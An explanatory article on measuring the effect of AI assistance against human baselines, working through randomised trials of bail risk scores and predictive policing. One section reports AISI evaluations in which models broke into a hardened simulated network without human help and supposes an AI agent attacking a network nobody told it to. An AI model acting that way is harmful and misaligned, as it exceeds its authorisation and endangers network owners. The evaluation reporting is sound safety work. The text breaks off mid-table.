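# How to measure the real-world effect of AI assistance against a credible human baseline

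## What it means to measure the effect of AI assistance

Measuring the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) assistance means comparing what people achieve with an AI system to what the same people would have achieved without it. Researchers call the difference *uplift*, though it can be zero or negative. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to an AI system, or use of it, changes human performance on a task relative to a control group. They concede that the name is a misnomer, since not every such study finds an improvement.

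Measuring the effect of AI assistance requires testing people using the tool, not just the tool itself, because in courts, hospitals and most offices a person decides what to do with the tool's output and can ignore it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, therefore distinguishes three questions that need separate answers: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided human, and what happens when a human decides with its advice.

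A tool's accuracy does not determine how accurate its user's decisions will be. In a hypothetical example, a judge working alone gets 80 out of 100 decisions right. A tool gets 90 right, and its ten errors are all on cases the judge would have decided correctly. With this same tool, the judge would score 80 by always ignoring it, 90 by always following it, 100 by following it only when it was right, and 70 by following it only in the ten cases where it was wrong.

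Measuring the effect of AI assistance means comparing decision-makers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three: the human alone, the human with AI, and the AI alone. Accuracy tests measure only the AI alone. Uplift is the difference between the human alone and the human with AI.

### One person, two outcomes

Y(1) is the result a person would get with the AI, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get without it. The effect of the AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Statisticians call the two results *potential outcomes*. Only one of them happens, and the other is the *counterfactual*, so the effect on one person can't be observed directly. Holland (1986) called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

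Sometimes an assumption gets around the problem. In Holland's example, flicking a switch lights up a room, and nobody doubts the cause because they can assume the room would have stayed as dark as it was a second earlier. His other example is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and cannot go back and spend the same year on the old one. People who use AI are much more like the child because they learn, get tired and remember the task.

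The table below gives both potential outcomes for six invented office workers, measured in reports finished per week. Three of them, chosen at random, then get the AI.

| Person | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Effect | Draw | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 7 | +3 | AI | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 0 | No AI | 6 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | +2 | No AI | 3 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | −1 | AI | 7 |
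| Ema | 5 | 9 | +4 | AI | 9 |
| Farid | 7 | 8 | +1 | No AI | 7 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **7.0** | **+1.5** | | |

In a real study, the researcher would have only the last two columns. The AI group averaged 7.67 reports and the other group 5.33, a difference of 2.33. The true average effect is 1.5, so the estimate from this draw is too high.

If Ben, Chloe and Farid get the AI instead, the difference is 0.67, and the average of 2.33 and 0.67 is exactly 1.5. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people get the AI. Each choice and its reverse give differences that average 1.5, and a fair draw is equally likely to produce either one. Random assignment therefore doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the average effect. This is what Holland calls the statistical solution, which estimates the average effect but not the effect on any one person, such as Ana or Dev.

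Letting people choose whether to use the AI can bias the estimate. Suppose the three who do best unaided (Dev, Farid and Ben) are keen on new gadgets and take the AI, and the others don't. The AI group averages 7 and the rest average 4, a difference of 3, which is double the true effect. The AI's effects on those three (−1, +1 and 0) cancel out, so they would average 7 without it too, and the whole difference comes from who chose to use it. Recruiting thousands more people who choose in the same way would shrink the margin of error without removing the bias. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, attribute the special standing of randomised experiments to the researcher's control over who gets what, which can eliminate this selection bias.

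The table gives each person just two possible results, which assumes that Ana's week does not depend on whether Ben has the AI. If Ben passes on what he learns, or if Ana picks up his unfinished work, two results per person are not enough. These effects are called *spillovers*.

### From a difference to an estimate

Not everyone who gets an AI system uses it. Say Dev has access but never opens the program, and finishes his usual 8 reports. The *intention-to-treat effect* leaves him where the draw put him:

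intention-to-treat effect = average result of everyone assigned the AI − average result of everyone assigned to work without it

Dev stays in the AI group even though he never used the AI, because moving him would undo the random assignment. He is the strongest of the six workers, and his reason for skipping the AI may well be connected with that. Moving him to the other group would raise its average from 5.33 to 6 for reasons unrelated to the AI. The intention-to-treat effect also answers a practical question, because a court or company that buys a tool gets access to it, with no guarantee that anyone will use it.

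Then there is luck. Across the 20 possible splits of the original table, the difference between groups runs from −0.67 to 3.67, so an unlucky researcher would conclude that a helpful AI does harm. A *confidence interval* puts a size on this. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true effect 95 times in 100. For two large groups the usual recipe is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where

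standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the results within each group, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. The draw in the table has a standard error of about 1.4, which gives an interval from roughly −0.4 to 5.0, and correcting for such small groups would widen it further. Reporting this as "no effect" would be a mistake, because the interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to double Chloe's output. With a hundred times as many people and the same spread of results, the interval would be a tenth as wide, about 0.3 either side of the estimate.

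This holds even if the six workers are not a sample from a larger population. Athey and Imbens give an example with ten people, five of whom receive a treatment. Even if we care only about those ten and observe all of them, the average effect remains uncertain because half of the potential outcomes are missing.

### What the judge and the patrol officer receive

Courts and police forces faced these problems well before chatbots existed. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first appearance, or bail hearing, that begins an arrested person's case in the United States. The person has not been found guilty, and the judge has to decide whether to release them until the case is over, and on what conditions. The two main risks are that the person will not come back to court and that they will commit a new crime in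 the meantime. Some states direct judges to weigh both, while New York law has them consider only the risk of missing court.

The judge works from a police officer's sworn account of the incident and whatever the lawyers add about the person's job, family and record. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial, the judge mainly chooses between a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return, and *cash bail*, which the person must deposit before leaving. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that this choice does not fully determine who goes home. Some people given cash bail pay it, and some given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked for a hold.

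The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds a printout to the judge's papers. The printout gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest. The PSA calculates these from nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) is short enough to work through by hand.

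For example, a 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and the total of 4 points converts to a score of 4. For new arrest, being under 23 adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, and the total of 7 points converts to a score of 5. The person has 2 points on the violence scale, below the 4 needed for the flag. If the same person were 25, the new-arrest score would drop to 4.

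This is "AI" only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each locality must write its own policy matching scores to recommended release conditions, so two counties can give judges different advice for identical scores. Dane County's policy combines the scores with other information, such as the type of charge, into an overall recommendation. The judge may accept, modify or ignore it. A decision that goes against the recommendation is called an *override*.

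Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* divides studies of the PSA into validation studies, which compare the scores with what people did after release, and implementation studies, which examine what happens once a court uses the scores. Only implementation studies can provide evidence about uplift, and many of them compare a court before and after it adopted the PSA along with other reforms. Such a comparison cannot separate the PSA's effect from the effects of the other reforms.

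Place-based predictive policing gives its advice to patrol officers instead. The version that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* divides a police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about a city block, and borrows a formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in a box at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

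The term μ is the box's steady background rate. For each past crime in the box, at time tᵢ, the sum adds extra risk that fades at rate ω. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. At 4 a.m. each day, the software re-estimated all this from the previous 365 days of crime reports and ranked the boxes. Officers received a map of the top 20 at roll call, with orders to spend their spare time in them.

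*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested HunchLab, which uses cells of almost the same size (500 feet across) but many more inputs, including bus stops, schools, household income and the day of the week. The software builds several hundred decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and converts the result into an expected number of crimes per cell. Both systems produce a map, which can prevent burglaries only if officers go to the places it marks and do something useful there.

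Experiments on advice to judges predate all of this software. The Vera Institute of Justice's *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process* (2003) describes the Manhattan Bail Project, whose staff began scoring defendants' community ties and recommending releases to judges in 1961. Goldkamp and Gottfredson's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1985) reports an experiment in which eight randomly chosen Philadelphia judges used bail guidelines while eight others decided without them.

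### How far the likeness goes

These fields are instructive because research in them already faces the difficulties of studying AI. A person with habits, a workload and legal authority decides what to do with the tool's advice. The outcome that matters, such as a missed court date, may come months later. The studies also take place in working institutions, where a researcher can't simply tell staff how to act.

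A points table always gives the same record the same scores, so researchers could spend about 30 months assigning cases in Dane County. A general-purpose AI model can change within months, sometimes in the middle of a study. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, and changing models and changing baselines were among their main complaints. Users change as well. One interviewee objected that studies often fail to separate how well people perform with AI now from how well they would perform after a few years of getting better at using it.

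Another difference is that participants in the no-AI group of a modern study can use a chatbot on their phones, whereas a Dane County judge without the printout had no PSA recommendation to look at. Use of AI by people assigned to work without it is called *contamination*, and it makes the two groups more alike than the researchers intended.

General-purpose AI can also do some of the work by itself. The PSA and crime forecasts only inform the people who hold hearings and patrol streets, but a current AI system can write a whole report, so "assistance" covers everything from a hint to a finished job. In a bail court, the AI-alone comparison is mostly hypothetical, because a human has to make the final decision. For a lot of office work, an employer could actually use AI alone, and a study that leaves out this comparison may miss the one the employer cares about most.

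The counterfactual, compliance and feedback cause problems in both the court and police studies and the newer AI ones. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI, and researchers have to decide what "without the AI" means before they can estimate it. It could mean no tools at all, a search engine, or last year's model. Compliance is whether people do what they were assigned to do. It fails when judges override the tool, officers never reach the predicted box, or control participants turn to their phones. Feedback arises when a tool alters the data that people later use to run or evaluate it. For example, a patrol car in a predicted box may deter a burglary that was correctly forecast, which makes the forecast look wrong. For that reason, Mohler and colleagues tested the accuracy of their forecasts partly in Kent, England, where officers on patrol did not receive the predictions.

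## Choosing what AI-assisted people are compared with

Before estimating uplift, a researcher has to decide what the people without the AI will have instead. Suppose an accountancy firm wants to know whether an AI system helps its trainees prepare tax returns. It could compare the AI-assisted trainees with at least five alternatives, each suited to a different question.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Drawback |
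|---|---|---|
| Trainees with no tools | What does the AI add to unaided knowledge? | Nobody prepares tax returns this way |
| Trainees with their usual software and web search | What would change if the firm bought the AI? | Usual tools differ between firms and change every year |
| Trainees with a senior accountant on call | Can the AI stand in for an expert? | The answer depends on the expert, who is also expensive |
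| Trainees with last year's AI | Is the upgrade worth paying for? | A small difference can hide a large effect of both systems |
| The AI with no trainee | Does the trainee add anything? | It does not measure uplift |

If the firm is deciding whether to buy the AI, the natural comparison is with trainees using their usual tools, because that is how they will keep working if the firm doesn't buy it. Taking the usual software away from the comparison group would credit the AI with work that the software already does.

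Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that some studies limit the comparison group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others provide human experts or different software. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot arrived, so a study that gives the comparison group their usual software measures what Copilot adds to autocomplete, rather than to a blank text editor.

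### Control condition and human baseline

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two things that people tend to call "the baseline". The *control condition* is what the comparison group gets in a particular study, and the researcher needs it to estimate the AI's effect. A *human baseline* is how well people with stated skills and tools perform, which helps readers judge the size of the effect and compare it with results from other studies.

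Say 10% of novices complete a planning task with web search, 25% complete it with web search and an AI, and 50% of specialists complete it with web search alone. The novices with only web search are the control group, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. The specialists are the human baseline. The AI closed 15 of the 40 points between novices and specialists, which is more informative than the uplift alone.

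However, the study did not randomly assign people to be specialists, so the remaining gap of 25 points is not the effect of anything in the study. It could come from the specialists' training or from the kind of specialist who agrees to take part.

### An analyst and an algorithm draw the patrol map

One group can serve as both control group and human baseline, as in the predictive policing trials in Los Angeles and Kent. Mohler and colleagues tested whether their algorithm chose patrol locations better than police crime analysts did.

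Each day, the analyst and the algorithm independently placed the same number of boxes on a map, usually 20 for each twelve-hour shift. The analysts could use any information and method they liked. The three analysts in Los Angeles spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day on crime maps and recent reports, and mostly put their boxes on small clusters of new crimes. The analyst in Kent spent 3 to 4 hours a day and relied mainly on the homes, workplaces and associates of known repeat offenders.

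In Los Angeles, a random draw then decided whether officers would receive the algorithm's map or the analyst's for the next 24 hours. Both maps were final before the draw, so nobody could adjust them in response to the result. The maps looked identical apart from the position of the boxes, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Across three police divisions, the draw selected the algorithm's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261. Because the draw assigned maps by day instead of by neighbourhood, the same officers policed the same streets with both kinds of map.

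Patrols can prevent the crimes that a map predicts, so the researchers measured accuracy on maps that officers never saw. These were all of the maps in Kent and, in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, whichever map was not randomly selected for use that day.

| Division | Share of land in the boxes | Crimes in the algorithm's boxes | Crimes in the analyst's boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
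| Maidstone, Kent | 0.11% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.32% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Maidstone, it would look over 80 times better than boxes placed at random, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. The ratios are rough because the counts are small. In Maidstone, for instance, the algorithm predicted 60 crimes and the analysts 42.

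The researchers compared the analysts with a simple rule that puts boxes wherever the most crimes occurred in the past seven days. Neither of the two analysts in the accuracy test did significantly better than the rule in any division, and in Southwest the rule predicted 2.9% of crimes while the analyst predicted 2.1%. In the Foothill division, 19% of the analyst's boxes were in places that had no crime during the trial.

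The analysts are a credible baseline because they are what the police actually had, but they are not a demanding one. The algorithm also beat the seven-day rule, by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.

### Did the algorithm's map reduce crime?

Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Anyone who knows the design would naturally take this to mean 7.4% less crime on algorithm days than on analyst days. It doesn't mean that. The figure comes from a regression of this form, which the researchers fitted separately to the two kinds of day:

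crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

Here μ is the expected number of crimes in a division with no patrol in the boxes, and β is the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol. On algorithm days β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes. Officers spent roughly 620 minutes a day in the boxes. The researchers estimate that this meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the 58.17 expected with no patrol.

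The 7.4% is therefore relative to no directed patrol, a condition that the random draw never assigned. The control condition was the analyst's map. The projected saving of $17.3 million a year for the Los Angeles police is also relative to no directed patrol. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million.

No one randomised the patrol minutes either. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare. Days with many burglaries are also likely to have many calls to answer, so patrol time would be lower when crime was higher even if the patrols deterred nobody. Patrol time also rose during the trial in Foothill and Southwest, so the regression would attribute any unrelated fall in crime there to the patrols.

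Then there is the comparison between the two maps. On analyst days β was −0.00047, which was not significantly different from zero, while the slope on algorithm days was. It's tempting to conclude that one kind of patrol worked and the other didn't. But a significant result beside a non-significant one does not show that the two differ. For that, we need the difference between the slopes, which is −0.00051, and its standard error:

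√(0.00043² + 0.00051²) ≈ 0.00067

The difference is about three-quarters of one standard error. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.0018 to +0.0008, so a minute of patrol in the algorithm's boxes could have prevented anywhere from much more crime to somewhat less crime than a minute in the analyst's boxes.

The random draw does allow a simple comparison of all crime on the two kinds of day, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. The published counts give the following results.

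| Division | Crimes per day, algorithm's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on algorithm days. Counts of this size have a standard error of at least 3%, so the true effect could plausibly range from a 7% reduction to a 5% increase. Better maps may well have prevented some crime, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Even an algorithm that only matched the analyst would have some value to a police force, since it did not need two hours of an analyst's time each day.

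The authors had a stake in the result. According to the acknowledgements, Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, a company that sells predictive policing services, and three more of the seven authors sat on its board of advisers. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to the simple count of crimes by assigned map than to the regression on patrol time, because the count leaves an analyst fewer choices.

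### When the comparison keeps moving

Many people's "usual tools" now include AI, which makes the control condition much harder to define than it was in 2012, when a crime analyst had no chatbot to consult.

Researchers often give the control group internet access but no AI. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so participants can get AI help just by searching, which contaminates the control group if the researcher meant to exclude AI. Blocking the AI answers makes the comparison cleaner, but fewer and fewer people search the web that way. Leaving them on makes the comparison realistic, but the study then measures what the new model adds to AI-assisted search. Either choice can be sensible if the researcher states it clearly.

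OpenAI instead ties its baselines to fixed dates. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain capability levels. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024.

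The 2021 date may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the company's announcement of the 2025 version.

To see how much the date matters, suppose 30% of novices complete a difficult task with a new model, and researchers compare them with three control groups.

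| Control group's tools | Success in control group | Success with new model | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| Web search in 2026, including AI answers | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| Best free AI model in 2026 | 28% | 30% | 2 points | 1.1 |

All three uplifts are correct. The first measures how much technology has improved a novice's performance since 2021, and the last measures what this model adds to what anyone can already get for free. A developer deciding whether a release would make the world more dangerous might reasonably look at the 2 points. A government deciding how well to guard against novices should care far more about the 30% and how quickly it is rising.

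If the reference is always the latest free model, every release can look harmless. In the example, the steps from 5% to 15%, 28% and 30% are increases of 10, 13 and 2 points, and only comparison with the fixed reference shows the total increase of 25. A person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Small steps are also hard to measure. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval around the 2-point uplift would run from about −11 to +15 points.

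The main problem with a fixed reference is that nobody can recreate the conditions of 2021. Researchers can block chatbots, but the web has changed since then, and participants may have had years of practice with AI. Taking the 5% from an old study would avoid this, but then people would not have been randomly assigned to the groups. A fixed reference also becomes less useful over time. Once every free model beats it by 20 points, almost every new model will too, and the comparison will no longer help distinguish new models from one another.

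If the budget allows, it is probably best to run two control groups at the same time, one with AI blocked and one with the best free model, and to publish every group's success rate. Readers can then calculate whichever uplift they need, which they couldn't do from a single difference such as "2 points". People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested agreeing on standard sets of control tools for common settings, such as academic research, so that studies by different teams would at least have the same baseline.

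### What a credible human baseline has to state

Developers also use human baselines to put a model's score in context when it takes a test by itself. These baselines are often too vague to be useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites Wei and colleagues (2025) for the complaint that reports on new models claim scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. That description could apply to a model that beats the average first-year biology student or to one that beats the average virologist.

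Many reports also omit basic testing conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and just one of those states a time limit for the human participants. This omission matters because people would score very differently with ten seconds per question than with ten minutes.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and drew up a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to describe who the human participants were and how they were recruited. Developers should also give statistics on human performance, explain any differences between the human and AI versions of the test, and describe how they elicited the human performance. Time, instructions and pay can all affect how well people perform. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer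 another comparison.

Companies were not yet fully meeting the standard when it came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports that three AI developers had published that spring. All three included some of the recommended details, but many were inconsistent between reports and a few were missing from all of them.

A standard like this improves the description of a baseline. The baseline can still be weak, but a good description lets others find that out. Mohler and colleagues reported the analysts' hours, methods and instructions, and they published the comparison with the seven-day rule that makes the analysts look beatable. They also had only four analysts, so their results depend heavily on how good those four happened to be. A study of AI assistance could likewise compare its participants with a trivial method. If participants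 without AI do no better than that method, either the task is odd or they weren't trying very hard, and the uplift will look larger than it should.

### When to test the AI alone

The Los Angeles trial compared a human's map with an algorithm's map but had no group in which an analyst drew the map with the algorithm's help. A standard uplift study compares people with and without AI, and never tests the AI by itself.

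A study that compares people using AI only with people working alone can't show whether the AI would do better by itself. Suppose people alone succeed 20% of the time, people with AI 45%, and the AI alone 60%. The study would report an uplift of 25 points but miss that people lowered the AI's success rate by 15 points, perhaps by rejecting correct answers. In a study of dangerous capabilities, the 45% figure would understate what a malicious user could achieve by starting the AI and leaving it to work.

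This concern is already real in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network without human help in every completed run. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

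The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though Zorz reports that AISI thinks a person steering the model could improve the results.

Uplift is a poor measure of a result like this. On this network, a complete beginner who started the model and left it to run would go from almost no chance of success to near certainty. An expert who could already break in on half of attempts would gain only about 50 percentage points from the same model. The uplift would mostly measure how good each person was without AI, even though neither would have done anything in the attack beyond starting the model.

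It would also miss the effect on the number of attacks. Each AI-assisted attack takes up a skilled person's time, whereas the limit on attacks by an AI working alone is money, and ten runs at the median cost come to $1,680. An AI agent could in principle even break into a network that nobody told it to attack. OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity reflects this shift, since OpenAI describes it as concerning what a model can do without a person guiding each step.

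A study needs an AI-alone group whenever the AI can do the entire task and someone could realistically use it that way. This group matters less for work that needs human hands, such as growing cells in a laboratory, although the AI could still write the plan alone. The AI should get the same task, time limit and graders as the human participants. The researcher should also run it many times, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

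Testing the AI alone costs little compared with recruiting people. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that testing another model in an uplift study means finding new participants. Researchers can repeat an AI-alone test with every new model and use a jump in the score as a sign that their human results are out of date. Bail courts are a harder case because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

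## Judging decisions when some outcomes are never seen: the Dane County bail trial

When a judge jails someone who would have returned to court and committed no crime, the court's records don't show the mistake. The opposite mistake is easy to spot, because the records show when a released person misses court or commits a crime. This gap in the records makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm helps judges make better decisions. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran what Imai and colleagues believe was the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real bail hearings. Statisticians have since worked out how much can be learned from the trial's data about the unrecorded mistakes.

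### Odd and even case numbers

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), whose Harvard Law School group ran the trial, describe the hearings in an interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Each afternoon a court commissioner, who does the judge's job at this stage, saw 20 to 40 people for three to seven minutes each. Staff sometimes didn't know who would appear until moments beforehand, and any confusion could keep someone in jail longer. The researchers therefore needed a way to assign cases that was instant and hard to get wrong.

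The researchers assigned cases to the two groups by case number, which a clerk gave out in sequence. If the number was even, the commissioner and both lawyers received the PSA printout. If it was odd, the software stopped staff from printing one. The court clerk usually read the number aloud at the start of the hearing, so anyone in the room could notice a missing printout. Alternating numbers aren't strictly random, but county officials could think of no way to manipulate them, and the two groups had similar backgrounds.

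The control condition was ordinary practice, in which the commissioner could already look up the person's record on a computer. The printout added the scores, a recommendation, and an organized list of the criminal history behind them. The trial measures the combined effect of these additions, so it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the list. This matters because Jason Hanson, the commissioner who heard the overwhelming majority of cases, told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the record of missed dates, and paid less attention to the recommendation.

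Assignment ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. Dane County made other changes during those years, such as dropping automatic drug testing for released defendants and sending text message reminders of court dates to everyone in its monitoring programme. Odd- and even-numbered cases went through these changes at the same time, so the changes don't distort the comparison.

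### Decisions moved but outcomes didn't

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Compared with similar people in the control group, people with high scores got cash bail more often and people with low scores got it less often. The summary gives the figures for people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest.

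| Score of 5 for new arrest | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No printout | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Printout | 45% | 30% | 25% |

These opposite changes can cancel out in the totals. In the interim data, which cover the first year of cases, commissioners gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the printout and 705 of 948 people with it. But according to the counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues, decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time without the printout and 76% with it, so the similar totals don't show that commissioners ignored it.

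None of this visibly changed what defendants did next. In the final data, 28% of people in the printout group were arrested again before their case ended, compared with 27% in the control group. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. This disappointing result is easier to believe because Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, also helped fund the research.

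The summary's conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is a bit too strong. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their 1,891 interim cases are around 40% of the total, which implies roughly 4,700 cases. With that many, the 95% interval around a one-point difference in new arrests would run from about −1.6 to +3.6 points. The trial rules out a large effect on new arrests in either direction, but it could easily have missed a small one.

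Hanson would not have predicted this result. Before the final results, Greiner asked him how he would react if the printout made no difference to crime, missed court dates or time in jail, and he said he'd be "astonished". He liked the PSA and believed it improved his decisions. A study that asked users whether the tool helped would have produced a very favorable report.

### Why crime might not have changed

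Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their current best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky people from safe people very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

The other is that cash bail hardly changes behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same under both.

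A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation matters. The printout changed decisions noticeably among people with a score of 5, moving 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If those 13 were typical, cash bail would have prevented misbehaviour by 5% of them, or 0.65 people in every 100 with that score. No trial of this size could detect such a small effect, however good the scores were.

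The evidence that the scores are weak is incomplete, though, because it leaves out people who stayed in jail the whole time and so had no chance to miss court. Suppose the commissioner kept the riskiest of the high scorers in jail because of something in the police officer's account. The high scorers who went home would then be safer than high scorers in general, and the scores would look less informative than they are.

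### Selective labels

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction, and here a human decision determines who gets one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *The Selective Labels Problem* with bail, where we learn whether a defendant fails to return to court only if the judge lets them go. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

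Estimating the missing outcomes from released people with similar records fails if the judge acted on information that the records don't contain, such as what a defence lawyer said about the person's job. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for the bias from seeing only released people's outcomes often don't work, even when the records contain everything relevant. If judges always detain a certain type of defendant, nobody similar is among the people they released.

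Another approach, which goes back to the 2017 paper and to Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. To test an algorithm, researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose ten more to detain. They know what the remaining 80 did, because the lenient judge released all of them. If fewer of those 80 committed crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra people to detain better than the strict judge did.

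This approach needs several judges who differ in leniency and receive similar cases. It also can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detained. It wasn't really an option in Dane County because one commissioner heard almost all the cases.

### Comparing two error rates without knowing either

Random assignment of the printout offers a different way around the problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed it in a preprint and then in a September 2025 article in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They ask how often the commissioner's decision was wrong, taking a new arrest as the outcome to avoid. There are two kinds of error:

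- A *false negative* is a signature bond for someone who then has a new arrest.
- A *false positive* is cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on a signature bond.

The false negatives are easy to count, but the false positives are hard to count because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Some of them paid and went home, but that only shows how they behaved with their money at stake.

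However, the two groups have something in common. Call a person "safe" if they would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Because the case number decided who got the printout, the share of safe people should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Every safe person got either a signature bond, which is a *true negative*, or cash bail, which is a false positive. Writing TN, FP and FN for the shares of all cases, with 1 for the printout group and 0 for the control group,

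TN₁ + FP₁ = TN₀ + FP₀

and therefore

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

Everything on the right-hand side comes from people with signature bonds, whose outcomes are on record. In words, if the printout leads the commissioner to release more safe people, he must be giving cash bail to fewer of them. Adding the change in false negatives gives the change in the overall error rate:

change in error rate = (FN₁ − FN₀) + (TN₀ − TN₁)

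(Readers who check the *PNAS* article will find the second equation with its sign reversed in the text. The theorem that follows it is correct.)

The interim counts that Imai and colleagues published are enough to work this out by hand.

| | No printout (943 people) | Printout (948 people) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (FN) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
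| Signature bond, no new arrest (TN) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail, safe on a signature bond (FP) | unknown | unknown | −0.7 |

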